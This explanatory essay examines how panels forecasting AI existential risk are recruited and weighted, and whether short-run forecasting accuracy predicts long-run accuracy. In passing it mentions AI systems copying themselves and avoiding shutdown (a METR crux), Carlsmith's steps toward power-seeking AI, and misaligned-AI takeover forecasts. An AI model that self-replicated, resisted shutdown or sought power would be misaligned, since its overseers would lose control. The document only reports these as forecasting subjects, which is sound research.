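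The team adjusted for several traits together, using a method pollsters call raking. To correct for laboratory staff alone, the team would count each of them 18 ÷ 8 = 2.25 times. But if those people have fewer ties to effective altruism than other respondents, this changes the panel's balance on that trait, and the team has to adjust it again. Raking repeats these adjustments across all the traits until the panel roughly matches the list on each. The team also used age, experience, gender, continent, education and community. After weighting, 12% of the panel had ties to effective altruism and 16% worked at top laboratories, both close to the targets.

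The experts' median forecasts barely changed. The typical change was zero in all three surveys, and the largest was 0.38 times the standard deviation of the individual forecasts on that question.

Reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody measured. In the example, suppose that half of the people without ties on the initial list are worried and would answer 5%, while the other half are relaxed and would answer 2%, so their true average is 3.5%. If the worried half are twice as likely to join, they make up two-thirds of the respondents without ties, whose average is then 4%. These respondents all get the same weight of 1.19, because the organisers know only that they have no ties. The weighted result for the whole panel is still 4.8%, when the right answer is 4.4%.

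The unmeasured trait in this example could be an interest in forecasting, a strong opinion about AI, or spare time. Weighting removes the resulting bias only to the extent that this trait correlates with a measured one. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they chose may not capture all the differences in opinion.

The small effect of reweighting also depends on what the panel was forecasting. The first three surveys covered AI's progress, its use in science and its spread through society. Someone's ties to effective altruism may be only weakly related to their forecast of AI's electricity use but strongly related to their forecast of extinction. A project on existential risk would have to test the effect of reweighting on its own questions.

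### Choosing people because they disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran what it called an adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides of a dispute work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people "concerned" about AI and 11 who were "skeptical". The concerned group were all domain experts referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

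Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and in video calls, and made forecasts. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25%, and the skeptics' was 0.10%. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%.

These figures cannot be used to estimate how large the risk is, because the organisers chose people for giving high or low answers. Averaging the two final medians, weighted by group size, gives about 10%, but it would give less than 7% if the organisers had recruited two skeptics for every concerned participant. The median of the whole group also depends on who was recruited. As long as every skeptic's forecast is below every concerned participant's, adding one person to either group would make the overall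 median a forecast from that group.

The study sought out superforecasters who were skeptical of AI risk, so it does not show that superforecasters as a group are skeptical. One reader of the results argued that if a long case for AI risk cannot persuade smart people with good forecasting records, the case is probably weak. This inference would be stronger if the organisers had picked superforecasters at random, because people recruited for a firm view are presumably harder to persuade than others.

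Such a panel can show where a disagreement lies. It includes equal numbers from both sides, which a random sample of 22 people would not guarantee, and the organisers can keep questioning each side until the answers diverge.

| Question | Concerned median | Skeptical median |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
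| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The severe harm in the third row could be extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The table shows that the two groups agreed on whether very capable AI would arrive this century, but disagreed about how soon it would take over from humans and what would happen then. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

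Participants also looked for "cruxes", short-run questions whose answers would change their minds about the long run. One of the best was whether an organisation that tests AI models, such as METR, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. At least on the questions participants examined, different expectations about the years to 2030 therefore did not explain most of the disagreement about 2100.

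METR (2025) and the institute recruited eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters for a pilot survey on what would happen if AI automated AI research. The survey was partly meant to find out where experts disagree most, but it did not choose people by their opinions. Eighteen people are enough to find those disagreements, but the median of the eight specialists' answers can change a good deal when one person drops out.

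### Why did experts and superforecasters agree in 2025?

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel three years later, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69% of the forecasts related to the pace of AI progress. The superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%.

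The panel had only 60 superforecasters, so it could have missed some small differences between them and the experts. A few of the differences it found were large. The median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 8%. The superforecasters were more optimistic about AI-discovered drugs, expecting them to make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. Still, none of these differences resembled the disagreement of 2022. The recruitment, the questions and the date had all changed since then, and any of these changes could have narrowed the gap.

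**The questions** probably matter most. The panel's first three surveys asked about capabilities and adoption, not extinction, and even the tournament's two groups had been fairly close on what AI would be able to do. The adversarial collaboration shows how much the question can matter when the people and the date stay the same. Its two groups differed by a factor of more than 160 on catastrophe, but by only two percentage points on whether very capable AI would arrive. The organisers had recruited people who disagreed about the danger, so the size of that gap is not informative, but the two groups still agreed about the technology.

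The panel also gives all its members background information and, where possible, a historical number to start from. Murphy and colleagues warn that this can make forecasts less independent. Two groups that start from the same number for ride-hailing trips are likely to give closer forecasts than two groups without one, but there is no historical rate for human extinction by AI.

Recruitment is harder to assess. The panel found its experts mainly through citations, conferences and employers, and relied less than the tournament did on channels close to effective altruism. If the tournament's channels had produced unusually worried AI experts, a broader sample of AI researchers should be less worried.

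The 2023 survey of authors offers a rough test, and its respondents were at least as worried as the tournament's AI experts. When asked about the next hundred years, they gave a median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. The survey's outcome is broader because it includes disempowerment, and people who spend a few minutes on a survey may write 5% when they mean "unlikely". Nonresponse could also have raised the figure. But the survey gives no reason to think that ordinary AI researchers are close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, so the tournament's choice of recruitment channels is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

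The date matters because the tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By 2025, superforecasters who had doubted that AI would progress quickly had seen nearly three more years of AI development.

The panel's eighth survey, which ran in April and May 2026, shows the effect of time more cleanly because it put an earlier question to the same people again. They had to judge how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies, on a scale where a "technology of the decade" such as the credit card is level 7, a "technology of the century" such as electricity is level 8, and the rise of humans is level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the average forecasts of those who answered both times:

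| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Gap | 0.36 | 0.17 | −0.19 |

The gap halved in about nine months because the superforecasters changed their forecasts more. Recruitment and wording had not changed, so they cannot explain this.

The superforecasters now even expect AI to advance slightly sooner than the experts do. The eighth survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can beat a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. Both groups gave a median probability of 80% that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to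 manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

The experts' median date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100, to which their median answer gives an 80% chance. Somebody who gave both median answers would therefore put the chance of this happening by 2050 at about 40% (half of 80%). The panel's members settle the question by voting, so participants are partly predicting how cautious their fellow members will be.

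The adversarial collaboration showed that people can agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will kill everyone. The organisers could most directly separate the three explanations by asking the experts and superforecasters on the present panel the tournament's question about extinction by 2100, with its wording unchanged. If the eightfold gap reappeared, the change of question would explain most of the apparent agreement. If it did not, the organisers could give more weight to the experts with ties to effective altruism, to imitate the tournament's recruitment, and see how much of the gap returned.

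## How do track records, leaderboards and short tests pick out skilled forecasters?

Panel organisers can hire superforecasters through Good Judgment, recruit from the top of an online leaderboard, or give applicants a test. Each method finds people who will be more accurate than average over the next few months. But the methods differ greatly in cost, and some also reward things other than good judgement, such as answering hundreds of questions or checking the news every day.

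### Superforecaster pools

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, write that repeating the Good Judgment Project's search for superforecasters would mean recruiting thousands of forecasters, asking them 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, waiting for the outcomes, and taking the top 2%. A project on existential risk can instead ask Good Judgment for people already selected this way, as the organisers of the 2022 tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel did.

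According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Across all the project's forecasters, accuracy in one year correlated at 0.65 with accuracy in the next.

The 70% is surprisingly high. Top scorers have usually had more good luck than bad, and because luck does not carry over, their next scores should fall back towards the average (regression to the mean). With a correlation of 0.65 between years, someone who beat the average by two standard deviations one year should beat it by about 1.3 the next. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 27% of one year's top 2% should make the top 2% again.

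One likely reason so many more did is that the project had put them in teams together. The Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters* reports that members of these teams were more likely than others to share relevant news and ask each other questions. Even among ordinary participants, teams were on average 23% more accurate than individuals. The 70% therefore reflects both selection and teamwork, and a panel that collects superforecasters' answers separately gets only the benefit of selection.

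Newer evidence suggests that the superforecaster title still goes with short-run accuracy. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, gave 200 questions to superforecasters, members of the public and language models. The superforecasters were more accurate than the public, more than ten years after the first superforecasters earned the title. The best models of the time did about as well as the public's median forecast and clearly worse than the superforecasters', but those models are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about AI today.

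### Why it takes about 100 questions

On a small set of questions, luck can easily outweigh skill. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that its author finished anywhere from the top 0.1% to about the 60th percentile on different sets of questions at Good Judgment Open. The best result came on a set of about a dozen questions. On many of them, the author gave a probability of roughly 20% when the crowd gave 40%, and none of those events happened.

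Small sets of questions also reward overconfidence. Suppose that ten unrelated events each have a 10% chance of happening. A careful forecaster says 10% every time, and a reckless one says 0%. There is a 35% chance (0.9 to the power of 10) that none happens, in which case the reckless forecaster gets the better Brier score. With 100 such events, the reckless forecaster wins only if fewer than five happen, which has about a 2% chance.

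Real forecasting data allow a rough estimate of how many questions are enough to measure skill. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) studied a later IARPA contest. In its 2019 season, 547 paid online workers answered about 55 questions each on average. The researchers split the questions into an earlier and a later half, each containing about 27 of a typical person's questions. People's average scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.54.

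A standard formula from the theory of testing, the Spearman–Brown formula, extends this to other numbers of questions. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores on two single questions, the correlation between their average scores on two sets of *n* questions is

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0.54 at 27 questions implies that *r* is about 0.04, so we can learn almost nothing about a person's skill from a single question. The same formula gives the share of the variation in people's average scores that comes from lasting differences between them rather than from luck.

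| Questions answered | Share due to lasting differences |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 27 | 54% |
| 50 | 69% |
| 100 | 81% |
| 200 | 90% |

These figures are approximate, because participants answered different questions and some questions are more informative than others. They also apply to forecasters of mixed skill, and telling the best from the merely good takes more questions because their skill differs less. Still, tournament organizers often settle on about 100 questions because most of the luck has averaged out by then, and doubling the number adds only nine percentage points.

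### Recruiting from leaderboards

Metaculus employs a team of "Pro Forecasters" for some of its projects. It ranks candidates by a weighted combination of three leaderboards, two for accuracy and one for the quality of their comments. Candidates also need at least 75 resolved questions, forecasts in several subject areas and a year's experience. The company looks for people who explain their reasoning clearly and will politely disagree with colleagues. It may also hire people who built their record elsewhere.

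By the formula above, luck would account for about a quarter of the variation over 75 questions. But the company reports that every current Pro has at least 176 resolved questions, and the median Pro has over 900.

Good Judgment can promote users of Good Judgment Open to superforecaster once they have forecast on at least 100 questions. As of 2020, it had not explained exactly how it chose among those who qualified. Keeping the details private makes the system harder to game, but outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy counts.

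A third platform, Foretell, had much lower entry requirements at first. *Foretell's Pro Forecasters Gear Up for Season 02* (Pineda, 2021) announced a paid group of 50 people. Most had taken part extensively and scored well on at least ten questions, and a few were chosen because they ranked highly on other platforms. Ten questions is very few, although active participants will often have answered more.

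Foretell later became INFER and is now the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Its *How our 2023 Pro Forecasters earned their spot* describes the Pros as consistently more accurate than the crowd and reports that three of the platform's ten most accurate forecasters were Pros. The selection process seems to have raised the group's average accuracy but missed most of the best forecasters.

The forecasting group Samotsvety also came out of Foretell. Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland competed there as a team and won by a wide margin. The group then grew by inviting other people with strong records, and some of its members are also superforecasters. An organiser who hires Samotsvety gets forecasters with excellent scores, but the group also chose people whom existing members knew of and wanted to work with, so its members can easily come to share opinions.

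### What a high rank measures

A leaderboard has to turn thousands of forecasts into one number per person, and every way of doing so rewards something besides accuracy.

Leaderboard rankings can reflect how many questions a person answers as well as how accurate they are. Metaculus's Baseline score compares a forecast with a blind guess, so 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0 and a perfect forecast scores 100. The Baseline leaderboard adds up these scores over all of a person's questions. The average Baseline score on the site was 13 as of November 2023. Someone who earned that average on 300 questions would have 3,900 points, while a much better forecaster who averaged 30 on 50 questions would have 1,500.

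The site's other accuracy leaderboard ranks forecasters by their average Peer score, which measures how much better a forecast was than everyone else's on the same question. When Metaculus tried a plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, nearly all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus now adds imaginary questions with a score of 0 until everyone has at least 40. A forecaster who averages 30 on ten questions therefore gets 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5, and ranks below someone who averages 15 on 40.

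A forecaster's score also depends on which questions they choose, especially on sites that show a raw Brier score. A perfect forecaster who answers only questions as uncertain as a coin toss will average 0.25. Someone who answers only questions with a 95% chance of a yes, and always says 85%, will get a better average of about 0.06 despite being 10 percentage points too low every time. Peer scores correct for a question's difficulty, but they depend on who else answered it, so a forecaster can do well by finding questions that stronger rivals have ignored.

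Platforms also reward people for keeping their forecasts up to date. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a question that is open for five days and resolves as "yes". A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. Each forecast stands until the next one replaces it, so the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, and the final score is their average, 27. Someone with equally good judgement who said 40% on the second day and never updated would have ended up with a negative score.

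Under other scoring rules, people could improve their scores by starting late, because forecasting usually gets easier as the outcome approaches. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, point out that many studies of superforecasters used such a rule, averaging a person's Brier scores only over the days after their first forecast. Using data on 9,694 forecasters from a four-year geopolitical tournament, the researchers found that scoring rules that account for timing lead to different conclusions about who is good at forecasting.

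They recommend a version of the Brier score that counts errors more heavily as the outcome approaches, partly because superforecasters do better on it than on other rules. That is a weak reason if the aim is to check whether superforecasters deserved their title, because a good score under a rule chosen because it favours them is not independent evidence of their skill.

Of these distortions, the reward for updating is the most troublesome for a panel on existential risk. A person who follows the news closely and adjusts forecasts every few days can rank very high, but this habit helps little with a question about 2100 that the panel answers once or twice. Ranking can also reward imitation. Metaculus warns that people could get decent scores by copying the site's combined forecast, so it hides that forecast at the start of many tournament questions. It also calculates "spot" scores, which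 count only the forecast a person has in place when the combined forecast first appears. An organiser looking for good independent judgement could rank candidates on those scores instead.

### Tests of forecasting skill

Waiting for 100 questions to resolve is impractical for most projects, so psychologists have looked for traits that predict accuracy in advance. For the 2018 season of the IARPA contest, Himmelstein and colleagues gave volunteers tests that took 51 minutes on average. The tests included number puzzles, probability questions, a quiz on world politics, and questionnaires about how people think. The researchers compared the volunteers' scores with their accuracy on 188 geopolitical questions, which stayed open for about ten weeks on average.

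The tests, together with age, gender and education, explained 14% of the variation in skill between forecasters, and education accounted for nearly half of that. Past accuracy and activity became more informative than the tests after as few as 20 questions had resolved. Until about 40 had resolved, the number of forecasts a person had made was the best single predictor, ahead of accuracy, probably because it reflects how often they updated their forecasts.

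After 80 questions, a model that combined all this information explained 57% of the variation in skill. The model scored past forecasts using item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives more weight to the questions that best separate strong forecasters from weak ones. With a simple average of past scores instead, it explained 34%.

In a harder test, the researchers measured past accuracy on the first 60 questions, used the next 64 to work out how much each predictor should count, and tested the results on the last 64. They also used the predictions to weight people's forecasts in a combined forecast. The Brier scores here are doubled, so they run from 0 to 2.

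| Basis for rating forecasters | Correlation with later accuracy | Brier score of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | – | 0.271 |
| Tests only | 0.22 | 0.239 |
| Past accuracy, simple average | 0.28 | 0.251 |
| Past accuracy, item response theory | 0.41 | 0.238 |
| Item response theory and tests | 0.39 | 0.236 |

A correlation of 0.41 means that the best record of past accuracy explained only about 17% of the variation in later results, compared with 57%. Much of the gap arises because the 57% refers to estimated skill with luck removed, while luck still affects results on 64 questions. Organisers who read that a screen "explains" a large share of accuracy should check whether the figure refers to estimated skill or actual results.

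A weak screen can still be useful to a panel. Test scores alone had a correlation of just 0.22 with later accuracy, but weighting forecasters by those scores cut the combined forecast's Brier score by 12%, almost as much as the best method did. Excluding people is more drastic than giving them less weight. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* notes that an organiser who keeps only the top forecasters gets better forecasters but fewer of them, and a smaller group has fewer independent errors to cancel out.

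### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

The Forecasting Research Institute has since helped to develop a stronger test, which takes about an hour and combines puzzles about probability and patterns with some real forecasting questions. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes the data behind the test. Over seven weekly rounds, 1,194 people forecast quantities in areas such as finance, politics and energy. The last round took place a month before the outcomes.

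According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scores on the current version of the test explain 75% of the variance in accuracy between forecasters, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87 between scores and accuracy. The figures in an earlier version of the paper were just over 60% for the whole test and about 40% for the puzzles alone.

The puzzles are most useful to an organiser in a hurry, because the organiser can mark them at once. The forecasting questions improve the prediction of who will forecast well, but they take a month or more to resolve.

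Two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the test, so an organiser who admitted only people above that line would turn away a third of superforecasters. Most of the people admitted would also not be top forecasters. If 20 of 1,000 applicants could finish in the top 2% of a full tournament, and those 20 did as well on the test as existing superforecasters, about 13 of them would pass, along with about 237 others.

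That may not matter much, since the top 20% of people who took the test made forecasts about as accurate as the superforecasters'. The test seems to identify a larger group with similar average accuracy, but not the best forecasters within it. The earlier version was also better at detecting weak forecasters than outstanding ones, which would make the test more useful for setting a minimum standard than for choosing an elite.

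None of the main panels on existential risk has used the test for admission. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 adversarial collaboration took place before the test was published in November 2024. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel started later but recruited in other ways.

The test would be most useful for experts, who usually have no forecasting record. It would let organisers build a team of the best forecasters among people who know the subject, as Karger and colleagues proposed in 2022. But experts are already hard to recruit, and an hour-long entrance exam would probably put off more of them. Organisers could avoid this by admitting experts first, paying them to take the test later, and giving more weight to those who do well.

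### Skilled forecasters who disagree about AI

If these screens settled the question of AI risk, groups that passed them should give similar estimates. Samotsvety and Good Judgment's superforecasters do not.

In September 2022, Samotsvety's combined forecast was a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its designers did not intend, would take over by 2100 if no other catastrophe came first. In the tournament that ended the following month, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the disagreement, because an AI could take control without killing everyone.

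A better comparison comes from 2023, when Good Judgment asked 21 superforecasters to review a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The report argues that AI systems might seek power in ways that humans can't control, and it breaks the danger into six steps. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability |
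|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost nearly all its power | 40% |
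| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these give about 5%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' median was 1%.

Carlsmith's outcome is close to the one Samotsvety forecast, because both cover a permanent loss of control as well as extinction. They differ mainly in their dates. The dates alone could reconcile the two groups' forecasts only if the superforecasters thought that nearly all the danger falls between 2070 and 2100. The superforecasters had just reviewed the argument, so unfamiliarity with it is not a good explanation either.

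When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of many steps, small disagreements about each step can lead careful people to very different results. Someone who cuts each of Carlsmith's six probabilities by a quarter gets 0.9% instead of 5%. Someone who raises the first five by about 15% each gets just over 10%. Few of the steps resemble the questions on which forecasters build a track record.

The groups also formed differently. Many of Samotsvety's members have ties to effective altruism, and the group grew by invitation, so its members may have shared a view of AI before they forecast together. The superforecasters may also have started with a shared view, since many of them learned to forecast on geopolitical questions where expecting little change is usually right.

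Samotsvety and Metaculus both did particularly well two years running in a public forecasting contest run by the blogger Scott Alexander, and both give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. This is a reason not to assume that better forecasters worry less about AI, but it is weak evidence that they worry more, because it rests on two groups that the contest's organiser happened to single out, and effective altruists are common in both. The tournament's larger sample showed almost no relation between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-term risk. Giving Samotsvety and the superforecasters the same 100 short-run questions could show which group is more accurate over months, but that group's estimate for 2100 might still be the worse one.

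## Does accuracy over months predict accuracy over decades?

Forecasts usually get less accurate as the date they concern moves further away, but an organiser choosing between forecasters needs to know whether their ranking stays the same. Suppose Ana's Brier score is 0.05 on questions about the next year and Ben's is 0.10 (lower is better). If they score 0.15 and 0.20 over the next 20 years, both have become much less accurate, but Ana is still the better choice. If Ben instead scores 0.12 over 20 years, an organiser who relied on short-run scores has picked the wrong person. Most research on long-run forecasting has measured only the overall loss of accuracy.

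Forecasters' accuracy rankings are fairly stable over short periods. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) compares three pairs of forecasting seasons and reports an average correlation of 0.70 between people's accuracy in one season and the next, close to the Good Judgment Project's 0.65. Past accuracy correlated at only 0.13 with the accuracy of a single forecast, so even if skill lasted for decades, researchers would need many long-run questions to detect it.

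### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The closest thing to a direct test began as a side exercise in the project behind Tetlock's 2005 book. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997, each covering the next 5, 10 and 25 years.

Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare that it had nuclear weapons and prove it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible national border changes through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers chose subjects that change slowly, and left out countries like Iceland that nobody expected to build a bomb. Over 25 years, the change being forecast happened in 5 of the 42 nuclear cases (12%) and 9 of the 40 border cases (23%).

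Participants classified themselves as experts or non-experts. In 1988, four of the 13 agreed that a good part of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. In 1997, participants rated their expertise from 1 to 5, with 4 and 5 reserved for those who had written articles or other analysis on the topic. By this measure, 11 of the 34 were proliferation experts and nine were border experts, and one person could be both. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, which made the comparison harder for the experts than one with the general public.

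The researchers also scored two simple rules. One always predicts no change, and the other always predicts the rate at which changes happened, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | | |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.034 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.057 |
| Always the true rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
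| Always "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| **Borders** | | | | |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
| Always the true rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Always "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

The proliferation experts were more accurate than the non-experts at every time horizon. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%. The experts also raised fewer false alarms, although people often suspect specialists of exaggerating the danger they study. When experts put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

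The border experts had no advantage, and errors on border questions grew about 2.5 times as fast with time as errors on nuclear questions. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this difference may arise because the engineering problems in building a bomb are well understood, while nobody has an equally good theory of why countries break up.

These results are mildly encouraging for anyone who selects forecasters by their short-run accuracy. The proliferation experts were more accurate than the non-experts at both 5 and 25 years, while the border experts were about as accurate as the non-experts at both. There is no sign in the data that groups that lead early fall behind later.

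### What the 25-year study could not test

The horizons overlap, because a 25-year forecast includes the first five years. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so people who predicted this in 1997 got credit at all three horizons. Of the five nuclear cases in which a change occurred, only one change came more than ten years after the forecast. This was North Korea's 2006 test, and only four experts and nine non-experts had made the 1988 forecast about North Korea. The experts' lead at 25 years therefore comes almost entirely from events in the first ten years and from countries that never tested a bomb. Four of the nine border changes came after year ten, but the experts had no lead on borders.

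The experts' lead in the nuclear forecasts is statistically significant, but the test treats 126 combinations of country and period as independent, even though every change occurred in India, Pakistan or North Korea. However, the lead grew slightly when the researchers scored the forecasts as if Iran had also become a nuclear power.

Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to answer zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the probability of extinction by AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, and both estimates would have become zero on this scale. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone is good at distinguishing probabilities that small.

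The study by Tetlock and colleagues included no superforecasters, since the title did not exist until the 2010s. It compared groups to test whether subject knowledge is a useful way to select forecasters. An organiser who wants to know whether a good forecasting record lasts for decades would need to compare each person's 5-year score with their 25-year score. Even then, 34 people would give only a rough answer. If the correlation in the sample were 0.5, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7.

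The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose questions on which long-run forecasting might succeed. The researchers later fitted curves to the scores and projected them forward. The projected border forecasts become no better than answering 50% every time just after 50 years, while the proliferation experts still do better than that after 100 years. But answering 50% every time gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is very easy to beat on rare events. The "no change" rule, for example, scored 0.12 on the 25-year nuclear questions.

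### Adding up risk over a century

A forecast about 2100 also requires some arithmetic that short-run questions barely test. If an event has the same probability *f* every year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

A 1% chance of nuclear war each year means a 63.4% chance over a century. People who add the yearly risks wrongly get 100%, and those who average them get 1%.

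Tetlock and colleagues took each person's 5-year forecast and calculated what the longer forecasts should have been if the risk stayed constant. A person who gives 20% for five years should give 36% for ten years and 67% for 25. Simple addition would give 40% and 100%. The actual forecasts differed from the correct formula by 8 percentage points on average and from simple addition by 10, so people did somewhat better than adding. Most of those who started at 10% or more gave later figures that were too low, as if they found it hard to move away from their first answer.

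The researchers argue that good arithmetic and accuracy went together, citing as evidence that the proliferation experts came closest to the formula. This evidence is thin, because in their regression expertise had no significant effect on how far people deviated from the formula.

The 1997 group also gave probabilities that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat, and these forecasts are the nearest in subject to existential risk:

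| Period from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the experts scored better on the first two rows. The groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years, so knowing in 1997 which group would do better over the next 25 years would not have helped an organiser estimate the risk by 2097.

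The ranking also depended on a single outcome. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. The experts may have judged the danger correctly or been lucky. If the true risk had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war.

### Why older forecasts are little help

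In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser tried to score long-run forecasts published over the previous decades. The results were disappointing, for reasons he explained in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 but did not define "reliable". Others are precise, but the data to check them are missing. For a 1967 forecast of how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, the scorers found two sources that disagreed, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Forecasters seldom stated probabilities, and they had little reason to try hard when nobody planned to check their answers. Few exercises included a simple rule for comparison or could show why some forecasts did better than others. Even in a well-run study, the questions may have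 been very unlike the decisions a funder faces today.

Open Philanthropy also paid researchers to score a large set of old forecasts, and the scoring had further problems. One forecast from 1975 described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The scorers recorded an error of 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

Old forecasting exercises rarely had several people answer the same questions, so even perfect scoring would not show panel organizers who forecast better.

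When Muehlhauser wrote the review, Tetlock had publicly doubted that anyone could forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The nuclear results of 2024 are a modest exception. According to the 2022 tournament's report, as quoted by Big Think, it will be 10 to 20 years before anyone can begin to say whether short-run and long-run accuracy go together. The tournament's questions about 2030 will allow an earlier comparison, over eight years.

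### Accuracy at different distances

Forecasting platforms hold tens of thousands of scored forecasts, but few extend more than a couple of years ahead. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts each from Metaculus and PredictionBook, a similar site for hobbyists. On both sites, a forecast's Brier score had almost no correlation with how long before the outcome the forecast was made.

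People ask different questions about the distant future than about next week, so this does not mean that the two are equally easy to predict. A five-year question may ask whether a stable country will still have the same borders, while a one-month question may be about a close election. When niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the early ones were less accurate than the late ones, as expected. *exploring metaculus community predictions*, which uses data from March 2023, compares whole questions instead and reports a correlation of 0.01 between a question's length and its Brier score across 1,374 questions. Only eight questions on the site had forecasts from five years before the outcome.

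niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can see before they might as well guess. For forecasts on the same Metaculus question, one type of curve put the average limit at 4.4 years, and another put it at about 500 billion billion years. The data clearly contain very little information about decades. The public Metaculus data also consist of combined forecasts, so they could not show whether the ranking of individuals changes.

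Two older sets of results compare groups of forecasters over different time horizons. Open Philanthropy reproduces an unpublished chart from the Good Judgment Project that shows how often people gave the right answer a probability above 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and roughly as well as they did at 125 days. Just before closing, both groups were almost always right. The superforecasters' advantage therefore grew with the time left before a question closed, at least up to a year.

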